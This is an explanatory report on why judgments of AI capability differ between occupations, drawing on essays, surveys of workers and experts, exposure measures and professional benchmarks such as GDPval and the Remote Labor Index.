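# Why judgments of AI capability split along occupational lines

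## What is being judged when people judge AI capability?

People in different lines of work often disagree about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and how fast it is improving. A programmer may describe a system that finishes a day's work unattended, while a lawyer or a nurse describes a chatbot that makes things up. Most of the argument concerns large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write documents and code. Newer versions also work as agents, which operate other software for minutes or hours with little supervision. It matters who is right, because employers, forecasters and governments all have to rely on somebody's account of what these systems can do.

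On 9 February 2026 Matt Shumer, whose company sells AI writing tools, published an essay on his own site that brought the disagreement to a very large audience. Losey (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening*, a reply from legal e-discovery, put its views at more than 80 million within days. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a shorter version published in Fortune magazine, Shumer (2026) wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical work of his job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product. Tech workers, he wrote, were "not making predictions" but reporting what had already happened to them, and other professions were next. He named law, finance, medicine and accounting among others, and said the people building the systems estimated one to five years. He argued that readers who had tried AI and found it poor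 had mostly used the free version, which he considered over a year behind the paid one.

Andrej Karpathy, who had led AI work at Tesla and co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took up the same disagreement in April. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) quoted his post about a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability". Karpathy gave two reasons for the gap. One, which Shumer had also given, was that many people had based their opinion on brief use of an old or free model. Willison (2026), a software developer who quoted the post on his weblog, added the example of ChatGPT's voice mode. It ran on a much older and weaker model, with a reported knowledge cutoff of April 2024, although people tend to assume that the AI they can talk to aloud is the smartest one.

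Karpathy's other reason was that recent progress had come mostly in technical work such as programming. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A computer can check whether code passes its tests, but there is no similar check for whether writing is good. Coding is also worth more to business customers, so the companies assign more people to it. On this account, both camps were describing something real. The voice mode would get a simple question wrong while OpenAI's paid coding agent spent an hour coherently restructuring an entire code base.

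This second reason is hard to reconcile with Shumer's essay. Shumer wrote that AI "gets better at everything simultaneously", and his argument that accountants will go through what programmers did this year depends on that claim. If Karpathy is right, an accountant who is less impressed by AI than a programmer is may be accurately describing how well it does accounting work.

Shumer's critics disputed different parts of his argument. Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, disputed the claim about what AI can already do. Shumer had offered no data to show that coding systems could write whole complex apps without errors. He had also relied on a well-known benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. Marcus pointed out that the benchmark requires success only half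 the time and covers only coding. He also cited a different METR study, in which programmers sometimes believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. These objections don't show that Shumer's own apps failed, but they limit what a reader can infer from those apps about anyone else's work. Marcus conceded that something had changed in the latest systems.

*Something big is happening in AI* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026) took nearly the opposite position. It agreed that AI could complete complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed and called this the one thing Shumer had got right, but objected to the fear and to his comparison with the start of the Covid pandemic. Techdirt's *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* recommended Shumer's account of how fast the models were evolving, but complained that AI's defenders were not honest about its harms. Mediaite's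 *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning* collected hostile reactions, including one from the editor Jeffrey Bilbro, who saw "a vested interest in spreading AI hype". Of all these critics, only Marcus argued mainly about what AI could do.

### Four questions that pass for one

A *capability judgment* is a belief about what AI can do now. It depends on what standard of success "can" implies. A model that completes a five-hour task on half its attempts can do the task by METR's standard, but not by the standard a hospital or a bank would need. The judgment also depends on which system a person has in mind and when they judge it. Karpathy's judgment of coding agents, as recorded on Willison's weblog, changed within four months while his occupation stayed the same. In October 2025 he had found them "net unhelpful" on a project of his own, but by February 2026 he was writing that such agents basically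 hadn't worked before December and basically had worked since.

A *forecast* is a belief about what AI will be able to do by some later date. *Fear of job loss* also depends on how employers and customers respond to that ability and what the law allows. Shumer expected physical presence, legal accountability and regulation to delay job losses for some workers. *Attitude* is whether a person likes the technology and wants more of it.

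An imaginary payroll clerk at a furniture factory thinks AI could already do about half of her tasks and expects it to manage most of them in a year. She isn't afraid for her job, because the owner wants a person to answer for the wages and she retires in eighteen months anyway. She still dislikes AI, because she enjoyed hunting down errors. Her colleague thinks AI can do very little and expects only small improvements, but he fears for his job because he suspects their manager believes the salesmen. He likes AI, which he uses at home for recipes. A researcher who asked the two only about fear, and took fear as a sign of belief in AI's capability, would wrongly conclude that he thinks AI is more capable than she does.

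Real surveys also show that some people expect AI to be able to do most of their work but do not think they are likely to lose their jobs. In its June report on how people use Claude, the model it makes, Anthropic (2026) found that over a third of about 9,700 users expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within twelve months. Only 10% thought it likely that they would lose their own jobs in that time. The users who handed whole tasks to Claude most often expected it to take over more of their work and were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. These people chose to use Claude, so the percentages do not carry over to workers at large. In a separate survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared job loss from AI, but that figure does not show how capable they think today's systems are.

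People's judgments of what AI can do are also distinct from their attitudes toward it. Axios distinguished "doubters", who still see AI as glitchy chatbots, from "resisters", who understand it, think they know where it is headed and want no part of it. Asking only whether AI is a good thing would combine the two groups.

The four answers influence one another. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and Anthropic's own staff, and in both groups the people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The groups differed on the forecast itself, since 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This compares one company's employees with the public rather than comparing occupations.

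Shumer's essay covers the questions in a few pages. It starts with what happened in his job, moves to what will happen in other people's, repeats a prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs will disappear, and ends by advising readers to build up their savings. A reader can accept the opening report and reject every later step, as Chilson and Frazier more or less did.

### Counting tasks

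Economists approach the matter from another side. They break an occupation into tasks and count how many of them AI touches, and they call the resulting share *exposure*. Four versions of it are in use:

- *Theoretical exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that researchers rate as doable, or much quicker, with AI.
- *Observed exposure* is the share that usage records show AI already doing.
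- *Reported exposure* is the share of their own tasks that workers say AI could do entirely on its own today.
- *Anticipated exposure* is the share that workers expect AI to be able to do at a stated future date.

The payroll clerk can serve again. Suppose that her job consists of ten tasks that take equal time.

| Task | Researchers' rating | Do usage records show it? | Clerk: AI alone, today? | Clerk: in 12 months? |
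|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer emailed questions about payslips | Model alone is enough | Yes, automated | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise new tax rules for managers | Model alone is enough | Yes, assisting | Yes | Yes |
| Write the monthly cost report | Model alone is enough | Yes, assisting | No | Yes |
| Draft letters confirming employment | Model alone is enough | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check timesheets for errors | Needs added software | No | Yes | Yes |
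| Calculate deductions | Needs added software | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reconcile payroll with the ledger | Needs added software | No | No | Yes |
| Enter new staff in the payroll system | Needs added software | No | No | No |
| Settle a pay dispute face to face | Not exposed | No | No | No |
| Collect signed forms from the factory floor | Not exposed | No | No | No |

In a single week, a woman working in one job has a theoretical exposure to AI of 80%, an observed exposure of 30%, a reported exposure of 50% and an anticipated exposure of 70%.

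The researchers count the cost report because AI more than halves the time it takes. The clerk doesn't count it, because she was asked what AI could do entirely on its own and she still has to correct the result. She does count the timesheets, because her employer's payroll software already checks them with AI. The usage records don't include this, since they come from one company's chatbot.

Most theoretical scores go back to *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). *GPTs are GPTs* rated some 19,000 task descriptions from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, on whether access to a language model would cut the time for the task by at least half, at a quality where the person receiving the work would not notice or care about the difference. Each task was classed as one where the model would not meet this test, would meet it alone, or would meet it only with further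 software built around it. The raters were the researchers, contractors experienced in reviewing model outputs for OpenAI, and GPT-4. When all three classes were kept separate, the humans and GPT-4 gave the same rating 65.6% of the time.

Measured exposure depends a good deal on the weight of tasks that need further software. Eloundou and colleagues' preferred measure gives them half weight, which would lower the clerk's exposure from 80% to 60%. Zero weight would lower it to 40%. In their human ratings, the average occupation had 46% of its tasks exposed at full weight, 30% at half weight and 14% at zero weight. Researchers were still using these 2023 scores in 2026. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed*, had seven newer models rate the tasks again with an up-to-date agent in mind, and adjusted the results to records of how people use Claude. Their index counted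 fewer exposed workers than the old scores at half weight, but more at zero weight. They concluded that the right weight cannot be determined from data.

Theoretical exposure is itself a judgment of AI capability, made by people close to AI about other people's work, which makes it even more awkward to use these scores to decide which occupation judges AI correctly. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their raters knew language models well but were "not occupationally diverse", and so might misjudge how reliable the models were in unfamiliar jobs.

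Observed exposure has the advantage of resting on behaviour, but it also has gaps. In the March 2026 report that introduced the measure, Anthropic counted a task only if the 2023 ratings had classed it as feasible and Claude's records showed enough use of it for work. Tasks Claude did by itself got full weight and tasks it assisted with got half, which would cut the clerk's 30% to 20%. For computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. The difference reflects the models' limits as well as law, missing software and slow habits. For instance, authorising drug refills was rated as fully exposed, yet Anthropic had never seen Claude do it.

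The clerk's figures follow the same order as those for Anthropic's users, whose reported exposure was higher than the observed measure and lower than the theoretical one. Anthropic suggested that its survey had reached heavier users, and that not everyone performs every task listed for their occupation. The sample also overrepresented computer and mathematical workers, who made up about 30% of respondents but only 4% of US employees. Reported exposure is still the measure closest to a worker's own judgment of AI capability, and anticipated exposure is the matching forecast. None of the four measures tracks job loss, and Mouchel and colleagues warn that exposure is not the same as displacement, or even adoption.

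### Why the answers might differ

Occupations may disagree about AI for several reasons, and more than one may be true. AI may have *uneven capability*, meaning that it is strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find equally hard. The technology is also still spreading, a process called *diffusion*, so workers may have tried different systems at different times. They may learn mostly from *direct task exposure*, meaning first-hand experience of AI attempting tasks from their own work, and then generalise badly to jobs they have never done. There may also be *selection*, if the people who took up AI already thought highly of it. Concerns about money and status may bias judgments too. Bilbro accused Shumer of this bias, and Shumer accused professionals who feel that using AI diminishes their expertise. People within the same occupation also disagree. In a June blog post, Willison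 (2026) discussed a split between enthusiasts and sceptics within software engineering, where the two sides had no natural way of learning from each other's experience.

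## How far do people in different occupations disagree about AI?

Among four recent surveys of beliefs about AI, the widest gap is between the employees of one AI company and the American public. In August 2026, Sacher and colleagues asked both groups mostly the same questions, including when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from everyday email to a Nobel-level scientific discovery. This question concerned only technical ability, not whether employers would want to use AI.

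The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do today, which is surprising because Shumer and Karpathy both described a wide gap in how people see existing systems. Their predictions differed much more. Among the staff, 91% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the other group. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the survey by 박정환, employed adults expected on average that AI would be able to cover 28% of their working time by 2030, while the staff expected 75%.

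The figures about people's own work are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem, because each person was judging a different job. A roofer who says 10% and a programmer who says 80% may hold the same view of AI, and both may be right. Some unknown part of the gap between 28% and 75% therefore comes from the kind of work Anthropic's employees do. The question about a Nobel-level discovery is a better test of whether the two groups disagree about AI itself, because everyone who answered it was judging the same thing, and the two groups clearly disagree on it.

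The two groups also differed on one question about the present. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of the staff. This need not contradict their agreement about what AI can do today. Two people can agree that AI writes a report as well as a professional would, and one of them may still save far more time because she has better tools, more practice, or a larger share of reports that AI handles well. But their agreement about the present is more limited than the headline suggests, since people who agree that AI "can" do something may still disagree about how useful it is.

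### One employer against everyone else

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the 10,980 adults through an opt-in online panel, which left out adults who never go online. It weighted their answers to match the US population on age, sex, race, education, region and household income. The researchers caution that such weights may not remove every difference between people who join panels and people who don't. Anthropic polled its own staff, received 1,334 replies from across all its departments, and did not weight them.

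Members of the public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The published percentages exclude these people. If a fifth of the public answered "don't know" about the Nobel-level discovery, the 39% who expected it would be about 31% of the full sample. The staff could skip a question but were not offered "don't know" as an answer.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* also reports that Morning Consult put the same questions to 7,613 adults in late September, and 44% expected the discovery by 2030, up five points in about a month. No other answer changed as much. With samples this large, chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

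These details would not close a gap of 52 points, but it is hard to say what the gap measures. Anthropic employees probably thought AI was important before they applied. They use the newest models every day, their employer's success depends on AI, and they are more likely than most people to write software for a living. Any of these could make a person more optimistic about 2030, and most people in the survey's comparison group share none of them.

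Sacher and colleagues chose the staff for their closeness to the technology, and they suggest that the two groups differ in how they have experienced AI's capabilities. That is plausible, but this comparison can't establish it. A company of that size also employs lawyers, accountants and recruiters. If its lawyers answered like its engineers and unlike lawyers at ordinary firms, the employer would matter more than the occupation, and the reverse would be true if they answered like other lawyers. A single average for the whole company is consistent with both possibilities.

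### Occupations that use the same product

Anthropic's Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, comes closer to comparing occupations because its respondents, about 9,700 people, reported what they do for a living and all use the same company's AI. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, linked each person's answers to as many as 20 of their sessions from mid-May to early June, and excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions.

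Respondents estimated how much of their work AI can do now and how much they expect it to be able to do in twelve months, choosing for each one of five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all". The estimates for today were already high, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. Close to six in ten respondents chose a higher band for next year than for today.

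People in different occupations differed in how much of their work they thought AI could do now. Reported exposure was higher in occupations with higher theoretical exposure and in those with higher observed exposure. It is mildly reassuring that workers' accounts broadly agree with two measures built by other people, but this isn't independent confirmation. Workers who believe AI can do their tasks will try it on more of them, which raises observed exposure. Programmers and builders have also presumably heard that AI is good at coding and bad at bricklaying, and may be repeating this without having tested it.

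People in different occupations disagree about what AI can do now, at least in their own work, but they expect about the same gain over the coming year. Anthropic drew one line through the occupations' reported exposure and another through their anticipated exposure, and the two lines were almost parallel. In its example, a software engineer and a construction manager expect roughly the same amount of progress in their respective jobs. To illustrate with invented numbers, the engineer might go from 55% to 67% and the manager from 30% to 42%.

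The survey's answers differ from what Karpathy's account would suggest. If recent progress has come mostly in programming, and people expect the progress they have recently seen to continue, then programmers should expect much larger gains than construction managers do. The answers are closer to Shumer's claim that AI improves at everything at once. But they are only expectations, and people can share an expectation because they read the same news.

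The method could hide some differences. Anthropic treated every answer as the midpoint of its band, so a worker who expected a small improvement within one band counted as expecting none. Workers who already answered "nearly all" could not choose a higher band, which would reduce the measured gain most in the occupations that AI affects most. The true lines may therefore spread apart a little more than the published ones. Anthropic also combined occupations with few respondents to protect respondents' privacy.

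The sample is a bigger concern. Managers made up 23% of respondents but hold 7% of US jobs, and only 12% of respondents were women. Few respondents were drivers, cooks or building workers. The construction managers in the sample had used Claude at least five times within a few weeks, which can't be typical of construction managers. A survey that leaves out people who have never bothered to use AI will probably understate how far occupations disagree, because it excludes many of the people who have the lowest opinion of it.

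### Seniority, delegation and other people's jobs

Estimates also varied with experience. Respondents with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of their tasks that AI can do about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year did. When Anthropic asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, and why, respondents most often said that AI lacks the judgment and awareness of context that their work requires. Experienced workers in particular also mentioned building trust and managing people. Anthropic concludes that these workers may have built up expertise that is hard for AI to imitate.

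Junior and senior people in the same occupation may also do different work. A first-year lawyer may spend her days summarising documents, while a partner at the same firm spends his calming clients. An occupational database would list both as lawyers. If she says 60% and he says 50%, both may be describing their own work accurately. Experience, like occupation, made almost no difference to how much improvement people expected over the next year. Respondents in rich countries reported about ten points less exposure than those elsewhere but expected about the same gain.

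The survey also compared people by how they use Claude. Anthropic counts a session as automated when the user hands over a task with little or no further input, as in "translate this document". Users with more automated sessions reported that AI could already do more of their work, and they also expected more of it next year. The result was the same when Anthropic instead compared people by the share of their use that was for work or in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic raises two possible explanations, and the correlation fits both. These users may have watched AI finish whole tasks and correctly concluded that it is capable, or they may have already believed in it and so delegated more.

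Respondents worried more about other people's jobs than about their own. Of the 10% who thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, only 38% gave AI as a reason. Yet over a third of all respondents put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60%. Part of this difference may arise because a person has one job but may have several junior colleagues, any one of whom could be let go. But early-career workers were themselves the most concerned about losing their jobs, and they also reported that AI could do the largest share of their tasks, so their fear of job loss was consistent with their judgment of AI's capability.

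### Experts from different professions

When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025, it reported that experts expected faster progress than the public did, but it found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. If occupation shaped people's views of AI very strongly, one would expect economists and computer scientists to disagree even when both study AI. The panel collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments.

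In later results, the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public are also often close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the panel's fourth wave, from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The median forecast was 86 among superforecasters and 83 among the public. The difference between experts and superforecasters was not statistically significant.

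The public was not always the most cautious group. Respondents to one question forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion. The median member of the public gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2031. The median expert said 2032 and the median superforecaster 2033. All three groups gave it a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Experts and superforecasters also differed a little on what share of new recruits at the top 15 technology companies would have a year's experience or less by the end of 2040. The experts expected 7.8% and the superforecasters 10%.

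Hardly any of this concerns what AI can do, since data centres depend on investors and power supplies, and the hiring of juniors depends on the economy. A question about a set of hard programming problems is more directly about capability. The median expert thought that the best AI would solve 33% of them by the end of 2030, a score that one model reached soon after the survey closed. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. The superforecasters share the same kind of track record and answered the same question, yet the gap between their most optimistic quarter and the median expert is larger than most of the gaps between groups.

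People can also agree on a number for different reasons, which the medians don't show. In their written explanations, some of the panel's forecasters saw data centre construction as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies raise their revenues without hiring.

Occupation may still matter even though the panel's economists and computer scientists don't differ in their judgments of AI. The institute recruited the economists because they know about AI. They follow the same developments as the computer scientists and probably read some of the same papers. The lack of a difference suggests that professional training doesn't have much effect on people who already pay close attention to AI, but it is little evidence about people who don't, such as an accountant who doesn't follow the field.

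### Wide disagreement inside every group

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared five groups in more detail: economists, employees of the companies behind the most advanced models, policy researchers at US think tanks, superforecasters and members of the public. The economists had published on AI, spoken at major conferences about it, or taught at one of the top 100 economics departments.

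Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- In the slow one, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate one, it can handle almost all programming jobs of five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do.
- In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including all freelance programmers and paralegals, and can write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

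Respondents were asked to judge ability, not adoption, and to count an ability only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. This standard is stricter than that of most surveys, and much stricter than that of a benchmark that requires success only half the time.

On average, economists gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress, and all five groups expected substantial advances by 2030. The choice of scenarios may have raised these forecasts, because even the slow scenario describes a strong system. Someone who thought AI would stall had to favor the same scenario as someone who expected steady improvement. The word "moderate" may also have made the middle scenario look like the sensible choice, although it includes self-driving taxis that can go anywhere a human can drive.

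In every group, the median respondent expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, above the usual forecasts from government agencies and private firms of around 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Forecasts varied much more within groups than between them, so knowing whether someone worked at an AI company or in an economics department would tell you little about their forecast.

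Economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but they varied more when Karger and colleagues asked them to assume rapid progress. In that case, their central forecast was 3.5% annual growth, with the share of adults working or looking for work falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. All the expert groups together expected growth of around 4% and the same fall in participation, and they attributed about half of that fall, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI. These would be large changes, but Karger and colleagues note that the United States had similar growth after the Second World War and similar participation before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

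### Where the experts' disagreement comes from

Two experts may expect different growth because they disagree about how good AI will become, or because they disagree about what very good AI would do to an economy. Karger and colleagues could separate these because they asked about both. A person's overall forecast should roughly equal the growth she expects in each scenario, multiplied by the probability she gives it, and added up:

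overall growth = p(slow) × g(slow) + p(moderate) × g(moderate) + p(rapid) × g(rapid)

Consider two imaginary economists, Ann and Bill, who both expect growth of 4% if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. Ann gives rapid progress a 10% chance and Bill gives it 40%, so her overall forecast is 2.2% and his is 2.8%. The 0.6-point difference comes entirely from the probabilities they assign to rapid progress.

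Carla and Dev both give rapid AI progress a 25% chance and expect 2% growth without it. Carla thinks rapid progress would raise growth to only 2.5%, because people would take years to reorganise their companies around it. Dev thinks it would raise growth to 8%. Carla's overall forecast is therefore about 2.1% and Dev's is 3.5%. Their forecasts differ by more than Ann's and Bill's, even though they agree on how likely rapid AI progress is.

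A variance decomposition measures how much of the spread in a sample's forecasts comes from differences in the probabilities people assign and how much from differences in the growth rates they expect. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from the growth rates. They contrast this with a view they attribute to Cunningham, that people disagree about AI's economic effects mostly because they disagree about the pace of AI progress.

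This finding concerns forecasts of things like growth and employment. Experts may still disagree about AI's abilities, but that disagreement accounts for less of the spread in these forecasts. By contrast, their views about the economy would have little effect on their forecasts of when AI will write a prize-winning novel.

### Do the surveys contradict each other?

Sacher and colleagues and Karger and colleagues seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether people disagree mainly about AI or about economics. In Sacher and colleagues' survey, Anthropic's staff and the public had very different expectations of AI's abilities, but the link between AI doing more of one's own work and higher unemployment was about equally strong in both groups. The disagreement there appears to be about AI rather than economics, whereas Karger and colleagues found that it is mostly about economics.

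Much of the conflict between Sacher and colleagues and Karger and colleagues disappears because they were explaining different things. Sacher and colleagues asked why two groups have different averages. Karger and colleagues asked why individual experts differ from one another, and most of those differences lay within groups. Suppose everyone at an AI company expects faster progress than everyone outside it, but people in both places disagree widely about how progress would affect growth. Beliefs about the speed of progress would then explain the gap between the two averages, while beliefs about economics would explain most of the variation among individuals. Similarly, two groups can show the same average link between AI at work and unemployment even though individuals within each group vary widely.

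The method used to produce growth figures also affects how much disagreement they can show. Sacher and colleagues published growth figures too, but they calculated them instead of asking respondents to forecast growth. They put each person's answers about AI's abilities, its adoption, the time it saves and related matters into Anthropic's own economic model. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports that the resulting growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the median US adult and 17.1% for the median employee. Because everyone's answers went through the same model, Carla and Dev would have received the same growth rate if they had given the same answers about AI. Much of the disagreement that Karger and colleagues found most important therefore could not appear in these figures.

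When Karger and colleagues asked people directly, the median AI company employee and the median member of the public both expected growth of 2.5%. Different dates and samples may explain part of the gap between 2.5% and 17.1%, but most of it probably comes from using a model of the economy instead of people's own views. The calculation also included only people who answered every relevant question. Only 3,259 adults did, roughly six in ten of those who answered about 2030, compared with 1,093 of the 1,334 staff.

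Even on these terms, beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed the most to the gap in growth, more than beliefs about what AI will be able to do. Time savings depend partly on AI's ability and partly on whether the software fits the job and the employer has changed the job to suit it. Karger and colleagues would probably count some of that as an economic effect, so the two studies are closer on this point than their summaries make them sound.

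One large difference remains, a gap of 39% to 91%, although Karger and colleagues describe the gaps between groups as small. If opinions about the date of a Nobel-level discovery had the same bell-shaped spread in both groups, the average employee would be about 1.6 standard deviations from the average adult, roughly the distance between an average person and someone in the top 6%. A gap that size would be large even compared with the differences within each group.

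Several things could explain this. Karger and colleagues recruited staff from a number of AI companies, and Anthropic's staff may be unusually optimistic. Their survey came out in March, five months before Sacher and colleagues' fieldwork, and opinions about AI can change within weeks. Karger and colleagues also asked for probabilities, which let respondents hedge between scenarios, whereas a question about when AI will make a particular discovery requires a date. None of these explanations has been decisively tested. But it would be unwise to treat the 52-point gap as the difference between AI workers in general and everyone else, and even more unwise to treat it as the difference between occupations.

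### The same forecasts, different policies

Economists and the public disagreed more clearly about what governments should do. Karger and colleagues asked about six policies. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work), and 13.7% supported a government job guarantee. The public supported both retraining and the broader measures.

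The median economist and the median member of the public expected the same rate of growth, so economists' rejection of a job guarantee is poor evidence that they take AI less seriously than the public does. The two groups may instead disagree about whether a job guarantee would work, what it would cost, or who should pay for it. The survey asked respondents whether they favoured each policy and also how they expected it to affect growth and workforce participation, because someone can favour a policy they expect to slow the economy a little.

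### What ordinary workers have been asked

Most of this evidence comes from people who build AI, use it often or study it. Surveys of the wider workforce tend to ask about other things. *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of American workers by the progressive think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the polling firm Ipsos, does separate broad types of occupation. It found that 54% of white-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. This is a large difference in exposure to AI, but it does not show that the two groups judge the technology differently, since workers who never use AI may still think highly of it.

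In the same survey, two-thirds of workers expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on people, and this share hardly changed with education or income. But workers' expectations for their own jobs differed by both. Among workers with a college degree, 46% thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. One in ten of those earning under $50,000 thought AI would replace their job altogether, twice the share among high earners.

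Here too, people in different positions had similar expectations for people in general but different expectations for themselves. But people's answers about replacement reflect what they think of their employer as well as what they think of the software. Anthropic's nationally representative Public Record survey, which was meant to show how attitudes to AI differ between demographic groups, has the same problem.

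A direct measurement would give a representative sample of workers one common list of tasks, as Sacher and colleagues did, and report the answers by occupation. It would ask about tasks from the respondents' own jobs separately, since the two kinds of answer mean different things. The existing surveys each supply part of this:

| Who is compared | On what | How far apart | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
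| Anthropic staff and US adults | What AI can do today | Similar answers | Sacher and colleagues |
| Anthropic staff and US adults | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% and 39% | Sacher and colleagues |
| Anthropic staff and US workers | AI able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | Over half and 5% | Sacher and colleagues |
| Anthropic staff and US adults who use AI at work | A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% and 26% | Sacher and colleagues |
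| Claude users in different occupations | Share of their own tasks AI can do today | Higher where measured exposure is higher | Anthropic |
| Claude users in different occupations | Expected gain in that share over 12 months | About the same | Anthropic |
| Claude users with 15 or more years of experience and those in their first year | Share of their own tasks AI can do today | About 10 points lower for the experienced | Anthropic |
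| AI experts, superforecasters and the public | Capacity of the largest data centres by the end of 2030 | 92, 86 and 83 gigawatts | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public | Annual US economic growth | Median of 2.5% in every group, with wider differences inside groups | Karger and colleagues |
| Economists and the public | Job guarantee and universal basic income | 13.7% and 37.4% support among economists; the public favours such broad measures | Karger and colleagues |
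| White-collar and blue-collar workers | Use of AI at work at least monthly | 54% and 21% | Groundwork Collaborative |

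## Does AI really perform better in some occupations than in others?

Comparing AI's performance across occupations requires giving it tasks that people in those occupations do for a living and having someone who knows the work grade the results. Several groups have done this. Scores vary with the kind of work, but they vary at least as much with what counts as success. The tests also leave out most of the parts of a job that happen away from a computer.

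### What happens when professionals grade the work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, compares occupations directly. It covers the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output and, within each, the occupations with the largest total wages among those that OpenAI classed as mostly digital. The 44 occupations include software developers, lawyers and registered nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For 220 of these, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and by a human professional.

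The best model tested in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human 47.6% of the time, but this varied a lot by occupation. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that graders usually preferred the two leading models' software development work to that of humans. Claude also matched or beat professionals on much of the work of editors and government grants specialists. Models appeared to do worse in occupations that depend on building relationships or working out what a client really wants, and in some occupations every model scored low.

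Programming was near the top, but so was editing, even though a computer can't check whether an edit is good. The scores for individual occupations are also uncertain, because each is based on only five graded tasks and two experts grading the same work agreed only 71% of the time.

File format mattered too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won outright on 14% of plain text tasks, 45% of spreadsheets and 48% of slide decks. An occupation whose tasks happened to call for plain text would look like one that AI is bad at. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain text tasks tend to come from different occupations, which makes it hard to say whether the format or the occupation is responsible. (Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard reports wins both with and without ties,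 so people can also quote two different scores for the same model.)

GDPval leaves out manual work, tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge, and communication between people, so its score for nurses covers only the documents they produce. The tasks also come with full instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. GDPval therefore probably overstates AI's ability in occupations where finding out what somebody wants is a large part of the job. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds tasks from 36 more occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers, but reports scores only for the original 220 tasks.

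### Freelance projects and one institute's own work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) set a harder standard. It tested AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compared each agent's files with those a paid professional had delivered, and the agent passed only if its work was at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

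Some of the earlier rise came from improvements to the setup around the models. By mid-2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work until it was good enough or the budget ran out.

The index compares kinds of project, and AI's results vary between them in ways that are hard to predict from how long the work takes a person. In mid-2026, models still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Yet they finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes when a person would have needed hours, so a music transcriber and an illustrator on the same freelancing site would have had good reason to disagree about how capable AI was.

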